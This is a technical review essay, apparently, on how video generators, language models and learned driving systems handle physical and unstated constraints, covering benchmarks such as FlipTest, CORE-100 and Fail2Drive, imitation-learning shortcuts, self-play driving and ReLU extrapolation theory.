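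Only 59 of FlipTest's 300 real-world pictures come from filmed events. The other 241 are edited photographs or synthetic stills, so their correct answers follow from how the researchers constructed them rather than from an observed outcome. The two AI judges agreed on 85.8% of the videos, and one matched human labels on 79% of a sample of 600. Errors of this size could change the ranking of the video models but can hardly explain the gap between 31.3% and 93.3%. Each model also made only one video per picture, so the test does not measure how much a model's predictions vary between attempts.

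### Other video benchmarks and driving simulators

Most benchmarks score each video separately. In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) generated more than 12,000 videos with five models from 2025, starting from real footage, and had 90 people with science or engineering degrees look for physical errors. They found at least one error in 83.3% of the third-person videos and 93.5% of the first-person ones, which showed kitchen work. The errors included objects that vanished or changed without a cause. Zhang and colleagues suggest that first-person video is harder because there is less of it to train on and the camera moves more. A car's camera also moves through the scene, but the kitchen results do not apply directly to roads.

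AI models were poor at finding these errors. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed the fault in 74.4% of the third-person videos with clearly visible errors and in 90.1% of the first-person ones. FlipTest's judges had the simpler task of naming the outcome, but the result suggests that another AI model may be unreliable for checking a video simulator.

*PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) stated the expected outcome in every prompt, as Luo's team did in its last experiment. The 459 people who rated the videos gave the two best of eight models an overall score of 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5. This result, like FlipTest's, suggests that large video models often depict an event badly even when the prompt describes it.

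A video model with a high realism score is not necessarily a reliable simulator. A video of a box resting on a desk can look flawless and still be wrong if the box should have fallen, and nobody can see the mistake from the video alone. Luo and colleagues cite Waymo's world model for driving simulation, announced in February 2026, as an example of how developers now use video generators. Suppose such a simulator has to show a car braking at the last safe moment, and then braking slightly later. If the simulated car stops in time in both cases, a driving system that would have hit something will pass the test.

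FlipTest did not include Waymo's model or any other simulator built for driving. Such a simulator may receive several earlier frames and the car's planned actions, while the models in FlipTest started from a single still image. Developers could run the same kind of test on a driving simulator by varying the braking point in small steps and checking whether collisions start to occur at the point calculated from the braking distance.

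### The car-wash question

Language models have a related problem with facts that people leave unstated because everyone takes them for granted. In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a follow-up test of 53 models, only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

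Li and colleagues point out that even the right answer proves little. A model may choose "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it tends to recommend driving. To distinguish these explanations, the tester has to remove the need for the car, for example by asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card. If the model's answer depends on that need, it should now recommend walking.

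For seven models with publicly available weights, Li and colleagues measured the preference directly as

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each answer. A positive s means that the model prefers walking. They calculated s for 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres, once for a trip to the car wash and once for a trip to get coffee. For coffee, s should start positive and fall as the distance grows. For the car wash, the distance should make no difference, so s should be negative and roughly the same throughout.

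None of the models produced a flat curve for the car wash. Each model's car wash curve had much the same shape as its coffee curve but was lower, with a correlation of at least 0.80 between the two. Qwen3-8B, for instance, first preferred driving at 1 kilometre for coffee and at 200 metres for the car wash. The need for the car acted as one more reason to drive, which a short distance could outweigh, and not as a condition that requires driving at any distance.

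One model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash in all six wordings of the question, but its curve also fell with distance. It had only a weak preference for walking to get coffee 10 metres away (s = +0.9), so the usual downward shift was enough to change its answer to "drive". Someone testing only the car-wash question would have concluded that the model understood it.

These models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) shows how much written reasoning can matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials when a short prompt told it to work through the situation, the task, the action and the result. Jo then put the same instruction into the long prompt of an interview-coaching product, which also told the model to lead with specifics. The model answered correctly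 in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another. In one case it recommended walking and then explained that the car had to be at the car wash. These small experiments used a single question, but they show that a model can state a constraint correctly and still recommend something that violates it. The same problem could arise in driving models that give reasons for their decisions, and researchers have begun to test those reasons by masking parts of the input.

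### Selectivity and over-caution

Li and colleagues also built two larger benchmarks. The Heuristic Override Benchmark, or HOB, has 500 questions in which an obvious cue, such as a short distance or a low price, points to the wrong choice. When the unstated constraint applied, 14 models chose correctly 84.2% of the time on average. They did worst, at 61.5%, on questions like the car wash one, where an object has to be present. But the versions with and without the constraint differ by about ten words on average, so something other than the constraint could cause a change in the answer.

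CORE-100 corrects this with 100 pairs, each made of two versions that differ by only a few words. In one pair, replacing "couch" with "lamp" changes the sensible choice, because a person can carry a lamp. Five people rated each version, and Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the best choice in both versions.

The score is called selectivity. Let pA be the probability that a model chooses the option that respects the constraint, such as driving, when the constraint is active. Let pR be the probability that it chooses the same option after the edit has removed the constraint. Selectivity is

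S = pA − pR.

A model that always responds correctly has a selectivity of S = 1 − 0 = 1, and one that recommends driving every time has S = 1 − 1 = 0. GPT-5.4 chose the constraint-respecting option in 92% of its answers when the constraint applied and in 31% when it did not, so its selectivity was 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. Li and colleagues call the 31% over-activation, meaning that the model applies a constraint that isn't there. GPT-5.4 would have scored 92% on a test with only active constraints, but its average accuracy across both conditions (92% and 69%) is about 80%.

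| Model | pA | pR | Selectivity S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

Nine of the ten models tested were less selective than the human raters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly more selective. The margins of error for DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 include the human score, so the order at the top is uncertain. The human score is somewhat too high, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to select pairs on which people agreed. The best models are therefore close to people on short questions of this kind, while others are far behind.

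All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real constraint, so it would rank first in an ordinary test, which covers only one side of each pair and can't distinguish over-caution from understanding. In the paired test it ranked fourth for selectivity, because in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually chose the constraint-respecting option on both sides.

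Car-wash questions, in which an object has to be present, remained the hardest type for most models. GPT-5.4 answered 47% of them correctly and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all of them correctly.

Testers who look at only one case in each pair can also misjudge attempts to fix the problem. Li and colleagues told DeepSeek R1 to first imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable. Its accuracy when the constraint was active hardly changed, but its over-activation rose by 0.31 and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. An AI grader given a description of the constraint made a similar mistake, marking 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in cases where the constraint no longer applied.

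The CORE-100 results describe models as they were in July 2026, and Gemini 4 has since succeeded one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) includes two models newer than those in CORE-100. Its benchmark has 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, with numbers added that make them look like calculation problems. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases, compared with 44.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, compared with 41.2% for GPT-5.4.

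These low scores do not show how often the models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that had already caused a strong model to fail. The improvement is also hard to interpret because every request contains a trap. A model that became more suspicious of all requests could score higher without getting better at telling possible tasks from impossible ones.

For a driving system, over-activation would mean braking unnecessarily. Let pA be the probability that the car stops when a sofa lies in its lane, and pR the probability that it stops for an empty plastic bag. A system that stops for every unfamiliar object has pA = 1 and would pass any test made up only of solid obstacles, but it also has pR = 1, and sudden stops on a motorway endanger the cars behind. Written questions do not test how a vision-language model in a car would respond to a sofa or a bag on camera.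 Testing that requires a system that drives, as in the Fail2Drive benchmark, which puts driving models into unfamiliar scenes in a simulator.

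## Driving models tested on unfamiliar scenes in simulators

Years before Fail2Drive, simulator tests showed that some driving networks trained by imitation stopped at a red light and never set off again. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) called this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. They trained networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator used for closed-loop tests. Each network received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command, and learned to copy a program that drove with full knowledge of the simulated town.

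### How copying produces the wrong rule

Suppose a recorded driver waits 30 seconds at a red light, and the recording has ten frames a second. The driver leaves the accelerator alone in the first 299 frames and presses it in the last. A network that learns "speed zero, so no throttle" gets 299 of the 300 frames right without using the traffic light. Using the light would correct one more frame, but the light covers only a few pixels, while the network receives the speed as a single clean number. Training reduces the average error, and replacing the speed rule with a better one would lower that error only slightly.

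The rule of giving no throttle at zero speed also does well on recordings kept back for testing, because the human driver in them always pulls away eventually. When the network drives, its own output determines the speed. After it stops for a light, the speed is zero, so it gives no throttle and the car stays stopped.

When Codevilla and colleagues trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of the same kind of driving data, the share of trips that ended with a stationary car rose with the amount of data. In most conditions, the networks trained on 10 hours drove best. The team also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, which pushed it to use visual cues such as free road ahead. This helped considerably, but some cars still got stuck.

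de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, described the general fault. In causal confusion, a network treats something that merely accompanies the driver's action as its cause. Their illustration is a camera that shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly. A network that relies on it will brake only when the light is on, but the light comes on only if the network brakes. Covering the dashboard would improve the driving, although it takes information away.

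Imitation learns p(A | X), the probability of the driver's action A given the observation X. Driving requires p(A | do(X)), the probability of the action the driver would take if someone set X from outside. The two differ for the brake light, because switching it on by hand would not make anyone brake, but this difference cannot be detected from recordings alone. With n candidate causes, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of true causes. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to drive with any of these sets, then narrowed the sets down by consulting an expert or letting the network drive.

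They also cited an earlier driving experiment in which one network received the car's past path and another did not. The network with the past path predicted the recorded driver's actions better, but it had about twice as many collisions (6.49 compared with 3.38) and needed more than twice as many interventions. The collision counts varied widely between runs, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

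Later work fixed particular cases. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) dealt with networks that repeat their previous action. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) trained a network explicitly to predict when to stop and go, after which only a few cars got stuck. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another instance of the problem. The general but expensive remedy is to let the network drive and have an expert supply the right action for the situations it gets into.

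### Planning from the car's own speed

A car's present speed predicts well where it will be in three seconds if nothing unexpected happens on the road. A network can therefore match most recordings by extending the current motion, with little regard for other traffic. Tang, Zhou and colleagues tested for this shortcut in *CausalVAD* (2026) by giving planning models false speeds. Setting the speed input to zero raised the average error of VAD-tiny, a camera-based planner, from 0.74 to 6.94 metres. It also raised the share of cases in which the planned path ran into other road users from 0.44% to 4.02%.

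Tang and colleagues then changed the planner to reduce such dependence. Their method uses a formula from causal statistics:

P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ P(Y | S = s, Z = z) P(Z = z), summed over z,

where S is the network's description of the scene, Y is the plan and Z is the context. If other cars brake mostly at junctions, for example, a network may learn to slow down at every junction, even an empty one. The formula weights each context by how common it is overall, not by how often it occurs together with s, which separates the effect of the braking cars from that of the junction. The real contexts are unknown, so the team grouped the network's internal representations into a few typical clusters and used those instead.

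With the speed set to zero, the changed planner's error rose from 0.54 to 4.80 metres. This was a smaller increase in metres than the unchanged planner's, but both errors grew about ninefold. The change helped most clearly when the speed was set to an unrealistic 100 metres per second, where the changed planner's error was 6.01 metres and the unchanged planner's was 18.31.

A good planner should use the car's speed, because braking distance depends on it, so any good planner would make some of this error if given the wrong speed. The test was also open-loop, comparing each planned path with a recording made at the true speed. In closed-loop driving on the Bench2Drive benchmark, the new training raised the success rate from 14.18% to 19.42% of routes.

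### Fail2Drive and its matched routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026) applied the paired test to whole driving systems. Its benchmark has 100 matched pairs of CARLA routes, which average 219 metres in length. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation or just an open road. The other has the same streets, traffic and destination but makes one change, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal. The changes come from 17 new scenario classes.

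Seven learned models, none of them trained on the new scenes, drove every route with three random seeds. The table gives the share of routes each model completed successfully and the drop relative to its score on the familiar routes.

| Model | What it receives | Familiar | Changed | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
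| Orion | six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | one camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | camera and laser scanner | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | true object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D (hand-written rules) | true simulator state | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The average success rate of the seven learned models fell from about 63% to 48%, and the mean relative fall was 22.8%. SimLingo and Orion both contain language models trained on far more than driving data, yet one had nearly the largest fall and the other had the smallest.

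The score of PDMLite-F2D, the driver with hand-written rules, barely declined. Gerstenecker and colleagues built it by extending an existing rule-based driver specifically to handle the new scenes, so its result is not evidence that rules generalise better than networks. The result does show that the scenes are solvable, which rules out impossible tasks as the reason the learned models failed.

For individual scenarios, the team combined the success rate (SR) with CARLA's driving score (DS), which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for infractions. The combined score is the harmonic mean,

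HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR),

which is zero whenever a model completes no route successfully. The scenario results below cover the four models that drove well on familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. With 100 pairs spread over 17 classes, a typical class has only about six pairs, so a large change in a single scenario is more informative than its exact size.

### Blocked roads and unfamiliar obstacles

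In one scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the entire road, and the car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until they disappear. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5% compared with the open road, and TransFuser++'s by 26.7%. In one case, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to continue at full speed and crashed.

The models had never encountered an impassable road in training, where obstacles always left a way round. All four had learned to stop, since they could brake for pedestrians and for cars ahead, but they had not learned to do so reliably when the road had no free space.

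A harder version puts a large wall across the road. Four of the five walls show a full-size printed picture of a road, and all four models' scores fell from around 100 to 0. SimLingo adjusted its path to the road in the picture and identified a printed vehicle. The pictures cannot explain all the failures, because the models also failed at the fifth wall, which shows plain bricks. TransFuser++ also had a laser scanner, which measures distance regardless of what is printed on the surface, and PlanT 2.0 receives no images.

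Obstacles that blocked only the car's lane were nearly as difficult. TransFuser++ scored 22.78 and the other three models between 11 and 12, compared with roughly 56 to 68 on familiar routes, where the models already had difficulty steering around obstacles. The new obstacles were large and plainly visible to the cameras and TransFuser++'s laser scanner. In one recorded failure, the laser points outline the obstacle clearly, but the network marks no object there. Many of the new objects came from the same collection as CARLA's standard ones, so an unfamiliar visual style probably does not explain the low scores.

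Removing objects from construction sites showed which cues the models relied on. A standard CARLA site has a large warning sign followed by traffic cones. Without the sign, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33.15 to 0, while SimLingo's fell only from 75.74 to 56.12. PlanT 2.0 depended on the cones instead. Without them, its score fell from 100 to 0, although the warning sign still blocked the lane.

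### A planner that knows where everything is

PlanT 2.0's failures matter most for the question of physical rules, because the simulator gives it each object's exact position, which rules out perception errors as the cause. In an earlier paper, *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025), the same three researchers moved objects around in the planner's input and looked at the path it planned. When they moved a construction site into the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if the site were in its own lane. When they removed the cones, it planned a path straight into the sign.

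They also placed the car at different distances from a construction site. From a moderate distance, the planner produced a correct path. From close up, the car needed to change lanes more sharply, but its planned path was much the same gentle curve, which would have caused a collision. The program the planner had learned from always changed lanes in the same way, so a memorised curve fitted the training data as well as one calculated from the available space.

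Almost 40% of PlanT 2.0's training data came from Town13, the simulated town used in Fail2Drive. When the researchers left Town13 out of training, the planner's score on CARLA's official test routes in that town fell from 28.6 to 13.4. Familiarity with the streets may therefore have raised its Fail2Drive scores, but it cannot explain the difference in score between two routes on the same street.

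### Where the models coped

The models did much better when the right response was to slow down for something unfamiliar ahead. In these scenarios the combined score fell by an average of 7.2%, compared with 33.6% when the models had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles and 53.6% when they had to behave in a new way, such as at the blocked road. In one of the slowing scenarios, a car ahead brakes hard with its brake lights off, which is close to a direct test of de Haan's kind of shortcut. The small average fall suggests that the models do not depend heavily on brake lights.

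The models still did better when an unfamiliar scene resembled a familiar one. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD responded better to deer and zebras, whose long legs look somewhat human, than to pigs and crocodiles, which they often misclassified or ignored. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided more often when an ordinary car, instead of an emergency vehicle, took their right of way. They had apparently learned which vehicles usually do this, and relied on that more than on how the other vehicle was moving.

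The models also mostly ignored things that did not matter, such as a crowd on the pavement or a construction site beside the road, and their scores fell by only about 4% on average. This is limited evidence of understanding, because a network that reacts only to familiar shapes would also ignore a harmless mailbox. TransFuser++ fits that pattern, scoring 93.7 in this category but 22.78 on unfamiliar obstacles in its lane. PlanT 2.0, by contrast, swerved widely around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way, apparently because the mailbox stood where CARLA usually puts traffic cones.

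SimLingo can also generate text describing its actions. When a group of pedestrians was walking ahead in its lane, the text often described following a car or cyclist that did not exist, and the model hit the pedestrians in 87% of cases. Testing whether such statements control a model's actions at all requires separate experiments.

### Learning from crashes instead of drivers

All seven models learned to drive from a small set of CARLA situations, so their failures may come from their training rather than from neural networks in general. Gerstenecker and colleagues call for more varied data. Self-play changes the training more radically. Copies of one network drive all the cars in a simulation, and each copy receives rewards for progress and penalties for collisions. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The network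 learns from the results of its own mistakes, without a human driver to copy.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving network trained at Apple in a simulator called Gigaflow. The network had six million weights and drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days of computing. Without further training, it beat the best specialised systems on three outside benchmarks, two of which use recorded real traffic. On one of the three benchmarks, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The team examined all the collisions and judged that the network could have avoided five.

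The network also passed several tests that resemble Fail2Drive's. When the team blocked the road 156 metres ahead of a vehicle, the vehicle took another route. A narrow vehicle squeezed past an obstacle, while a larger one in the same place turned around. A second network, trained to predict future rewards, gave low values to taking a sharp corner too fast and to closing quickly on another car. Skills appeared gradually during training. When all but one lane was blocked, cars trained for 100 million steps left their lanes and crashed, while those trained for 100 billion merged reliably.

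Gigaflow represents a static obstacle as a vehicle that does not move. The network therefore receives a wall, a sofa and a parked truck in the same form, and never has to infer from an image that an unfamiliar object is solid. PlanT 2.0 had much the same advantage and still failed, which suggests that a model learns more about free space from the consequences of its actions than from copying. However, none of the seven models tested in Fail2Drive was trained by self-play, so the two approaches have not been compared on the same obstacles.

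Gigaflow's figure of 17.5 years of driving between incidents comes from its own simulator, where the same network controlled every car. The team set all the cars to put safety first and reduced the random disturbances. Human crash rates come from roads without these conditions, so they are not a fair comparison.

### The simulator's physics and rules

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow's results on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy their network. In their early experiments, the cars took sharp curves faster than any real car could. The simulator had no limit on tyre grip, so the network had learned to drive as if cars could not skid.

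A car at speed v in a curve of radius r needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r, and the tyres can supply at most μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.81 m/s². The highest possible speed is therefore

v = √(μgr).

For a curve with a radius of 20 metres and μ = 1, the limit is 14 metres per second, or about 50 km/h. Sisask and colleagues added the limit and gave each car a hidden value of μ between 0.7 and 1.3. They also varied how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration. Without that variation, their networks made no meaningful progress in CARLA, whose cars handle differently.

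The reward also had gaps. It penalised crossing a stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars drove around it through the oncoming lane. There was no penalty for ignoring a stop sign or yield line. In 63 test scenes with two cars approaching a junction, the cars never collided, but hiding the yield lines changed their behaviour only once. The network had learned to avoid other cars, and these tests gave no sign that it used the lines.

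Its driving scores on CARLA's test routes were about 30, far below Gigaflow's 93. The better of its two designs hit other vehicles and pedestrians at broadly similar rates to Gigaflow, and most of the difference in scores came from traffic rules and navigation. Its networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on much less driving, so the results do not refute the original. They do show that self-play teaches whatever the simulator enforces, so a network can learn real braking distances without being told them only if the simulated brakes behave like real ones.

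Self-play also produces drivers that drive better alongside each other than alongside people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn of "alien driving conventions" and add a small amount of human driving data to counter them. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards the network for driving like a model of human traffic.

### Cameras and larger datasets

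Most self-play drivers receive lists of objects, but Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) extended the method to cameras in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*. They first trained a teacher by self-play on object positions, then used it to train a camera-based network in a simplified world made of boxes. Finally, they retrained only the network's perception part on real images. In HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator, the resulting driver scored 38.5 on average, while the same design trained on human driving scored 35.7. On the scenes that HUGSIM classes as extreme, where broader experience should have helped most, the self-play version scored 21.6 and the version trained on human driving scored 32.5.

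Xiaomi's *DriveFoundry*, published in November 2026, searches for cases in which its driving model failed, adds corrected examples and comparisons between possible actions, and retrains the model, partly by reinforcement learning. In the simulator AlpaSim, its model with nine billion weights left the road and came dangerously close to other road users less often than NVIDIA's much larger Alpamayo 2 Super. It also made less progress and had a lower overall score, so part of its advantage may come from driving more cautiously. Correcting known failures should make them rarer, but the overall rates don't show whether the model would handle an obstacle unlike any in those failures.

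### From CARLA to real roads

CARLA's images are only roughly realistic, and Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to driving in simulation, but they argue that robustness in CARLA is a necessary step towards robustness on the road. This is reasonable for models trained in CARLA, which are tested on the kind of images they learned from, but less convincing for a network trained on real video, which might fail in CARLA only because the images look artificial.

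Fail2Drive also cannot show how often a commercial car would hit a wall or a sofa. It deliberately uses rare and difficult scenes, and the seven models it tests are research systems. Companies train on far more varied driving, and some add hand-written checks like Waymo's, which could stop the car even if the network's planned path continued. But a commercial network that learns by imitation can still fail by the same mechanism, learning to respond to the cones instead of the blocked lane.

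Good results carry over less easily than the mechanism does, because they depend on the simulator's physics, sensors and scoring. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and found that about 84% arose because CARLA counts it as a violation if the light changes after the car has crossed the line, while their training did not. An equally small mismatch could hide a real fault. Mathematical proofs about a simulated steering network also depend on the simulated car. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that self-play drivers still need methods for moving from simulation to reality before anyone can make claims about the physical world. Xiaomi tested its model in a real car but established only that it runs fast enough.

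Tests on a closed track could provide some of the missing evidence. Testers could place a foam car in the lane on one run and a foam sofa of the same size on the next, keeping the test vehicle and its approach speed the same.

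## What mathematics says about extrapolation and prediction

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a range, while driving tests cover only the situations that testers choose. For ReLU networks, researchers have proved results about the output far outside the training data and about how hard it is to verify what a network does over a whole set of inputs.

### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

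As long as no ReLU switches between passing its input on and outputting zero, the network only multiplies its inputs by constants and adds the results, so its output is a linear function. With a single input, the graph is therefore piecewise linear, meaning a chain of straight segments, and its slope changes only where a ReLU switches.

The chain has a finite number of segments, so beyond some point the output is a single straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the output straightens almost as soon as the training data end, though in principle that point could be much farther away. They trained networks on various curves, then tracked the predictions outside the training range, moving directly away from the point where all inputs are zero. Straight lines fitted to these predictions always had an R² above 0.99.

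They also proved a theorem about this. Let f be the network's output, v a direction, t the distance travelled in that direction and h a further step. Then, as t grows,

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → βh,

where β is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The difference between the actual slope and β shrinks at least in proportion to 1/t. The proof covers networks with two layers, infinite width and infinitely small training steps. For real networks the evidence comes from the experiments, which included many depths, widths and training settings.

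A ReLU network can therefore extrapolate a rule correctly only if the rule is nearly linear in the direction of extrapolation. In the experiments, the networks extrapolated linear functions well but failed on squares, square roots and cosines.

### Braking distance at an untried speed

A simple calculation illustrates the problem. A car that brakes from speed v with constant deceleration a travels

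d = v²/(2a)

before it stops. Let a be 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. Suppose that a network has learned the distances perfectly up to 30 m/s (108 km/h) and then continues along the exact tangent to the curve. The tangent has a slope of 30/7, so each extra metre per second adds about 4.3 metres.

| Speed | True distance | Network's distance | Shortfall | Speed on reaching a wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
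| 30 m/s | 64.3 m | 64.3 m | 0 m | 0 m/s |
| 40 m/s | 114.3 m | 107.1 m | 7.1 m | 10 m/s |
| 50 m/s | 178.6 m | 150.0 m | 28.6 m | 20 m/s |

The last column assumes that the car starts braking when its distance from the wall is exactly the stopping distance the network predicts. At an initial speed of 40 m/s, it would hit the wall at √(40² − 2 × 7 × 107.1) ≈ 10 m/s (36 km/h). In this example, the impact speed always equals the amount by which the car's initial speed exceeds the training range.

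These figures do not come from a real driving network. A network that fits the curve with straight segments would usually end on one less steep than the tangent assumed here, so its error would be larger. If its last segment joined the true values at 25 and 30 m/s, its prediction at 40 m/s would be 10.7 metres too short.

Giving the network v² as its input instead of v removes the error. The rule, d = v²/14, is a straight line in v². If the network continues that line to v² = 1,600, it returns the correct 114.3 metres. The new input contains no extra information, since v² can be calculated from v, but the network no longer has to learn the squaring, which is the only nonlinear step.

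This works only while the deceleration stays the same. On a wet road with a = 3.5 m/s², the braking distance from 40 m/s doubles to 228.6 metres. A network that receives v² and a as separate inputs still has to learn to divide by a, which is another nonlinear step. Its designers could supply v²/a, but they would then have written nearly the whole rule themselves, and the network's success would be little evidence of implicit physical reasoning.

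### Algorithmic alignment

Xu's team applied the same remedy to gravity. They trained graph networks, which work much like the interaction networks described earlier, to predict how bodies move under each other's pull. Given only masses, positions and velocities, the networks did poorly on unfamiliar masses and distances. Their predictions improved when the team added the gravitational pull between each pair of bodies, leaving out a constant, as an input.

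*What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019), by several of the same researchers, had introduced the underlying idea, algorithmic alignment, a year earlier. A network aligns with an algorithm if its structure matches the algorithm's, so that each part of the network only has to learn a simple step. The paper measures alignment by multiplying the number of parts by the number of training examples that the hardest step requires, and a smaller result means better alignment.

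Finding the shortest route between two places is a good example. The Bellman-Ford algorithm repeatedly updates the shortest known distance D(u) to each place u by the rule

D(u) = the smallest value of D(v) + w(v, u) over all neighbouring places v,

where w(v, u) is the length of the road from v to u. A graph network that has "take the smallest value" built in only needs to learn the addition. An ordinary network would have to learn the whole repeated procedure.

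The requirement is stricter for extrapolation, where the steps left for the network to learn must be nearly linear. Xu and colleagues proved that this condition is sufficient for one simple graph problem and supported it with experiments on others. Building in the right nonlinear step helped much less within the training range, where ordinary networks can approximate that step.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) describes an extreme case. Researchers trained models on part of a sine curve, varying only how they prepared the input. The models had indistinguishable training losses, but their predictions diverged outside that part of the curve. Rules that fit the training data equally well can disagree by any amount outside its range.

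No network design extrapolates well for every function. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) tested a modified network that reduced the average squared error outside the training range from 1.172 to 0.082 for a sine curve, but raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 for tanh, a curve that levels off.

### How far the theorem reaches

Many current networks use smooth units such as GELU instead of ReLUs, and *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that the theorem does not automatically extend to them. A single GELU unit levels off at zero on one side and approaches a straight line on the other, but in the measurements, the output of a network built from such units kept growing on both sides. Kim (2025) found an exception for ReLUs as well. In *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, infinitely wide ReLU networks can follow a quadratic curve for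 unfamiliar inputs close to zero.

A more serious limit for driving is that the theorem concerns inputs that grow without bound. Speeds and distances can go well beyond the training range, but pixel values stay within a fixed range. A picture of a sofa in the road combines the same range of brightness values as a picture of a car in an unfamiliar way, so straight-line extrapolation does not explain why a camera network might fail to stop for the sofa.

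Xu's team also proved a second theorem, which is more relevant to unfamiliar combinations. An idealised ReLU network learns a linear rule correctly everywhere if it has enough training data and the data extend in every direction from zero. In experiments, networks made much larger errors when some directions were missing. Xu and colleagues compare this to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. Driving recordings could have a similar gap if they showed fast driving only on dry roads.

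### Predicting the output for a whole set of inputs

Bollig points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) that a network, like a computer program, follows a precise sequence of instructions. Predicting its behaviour over a set of inputs means answering questions such as "Does the network brake for every speed up to 40 m/s and every distance to the car ahead below 60 metres?" This set contains infinitely many combinations of speed and distance, and a test run covers one of them.

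Test runs can be misleading even for a tiny network. Bollig describes a network with three ReLUs that returns the larger of two numbers, and a second with the same structure but less tidy weights. The second network returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, all within about 0.2 of the larger number. But applying its published weights to the inputs 93 and 4 gives 96.5, an error of 3.5.

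A more systematic approach is to divide the inputs into linear regions, within each of which the network computes a single linear function. With two inputs, each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line, so ten units divide the plane into at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that later layers divide these regions further. Finding the largest or smallest output within any one region is easy.

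The difficulty is the number of regions. A single layer of 50 ReLUs with two inputs has at most 1,276 regions. The same 50 ReLUs in five layers of ten have at least 5⁴ × 56 = 35,000 for some choice of weights, according to a formula quoted in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). For 100 ReLUs in ten layers of ten, this lower bound is about 109 million.

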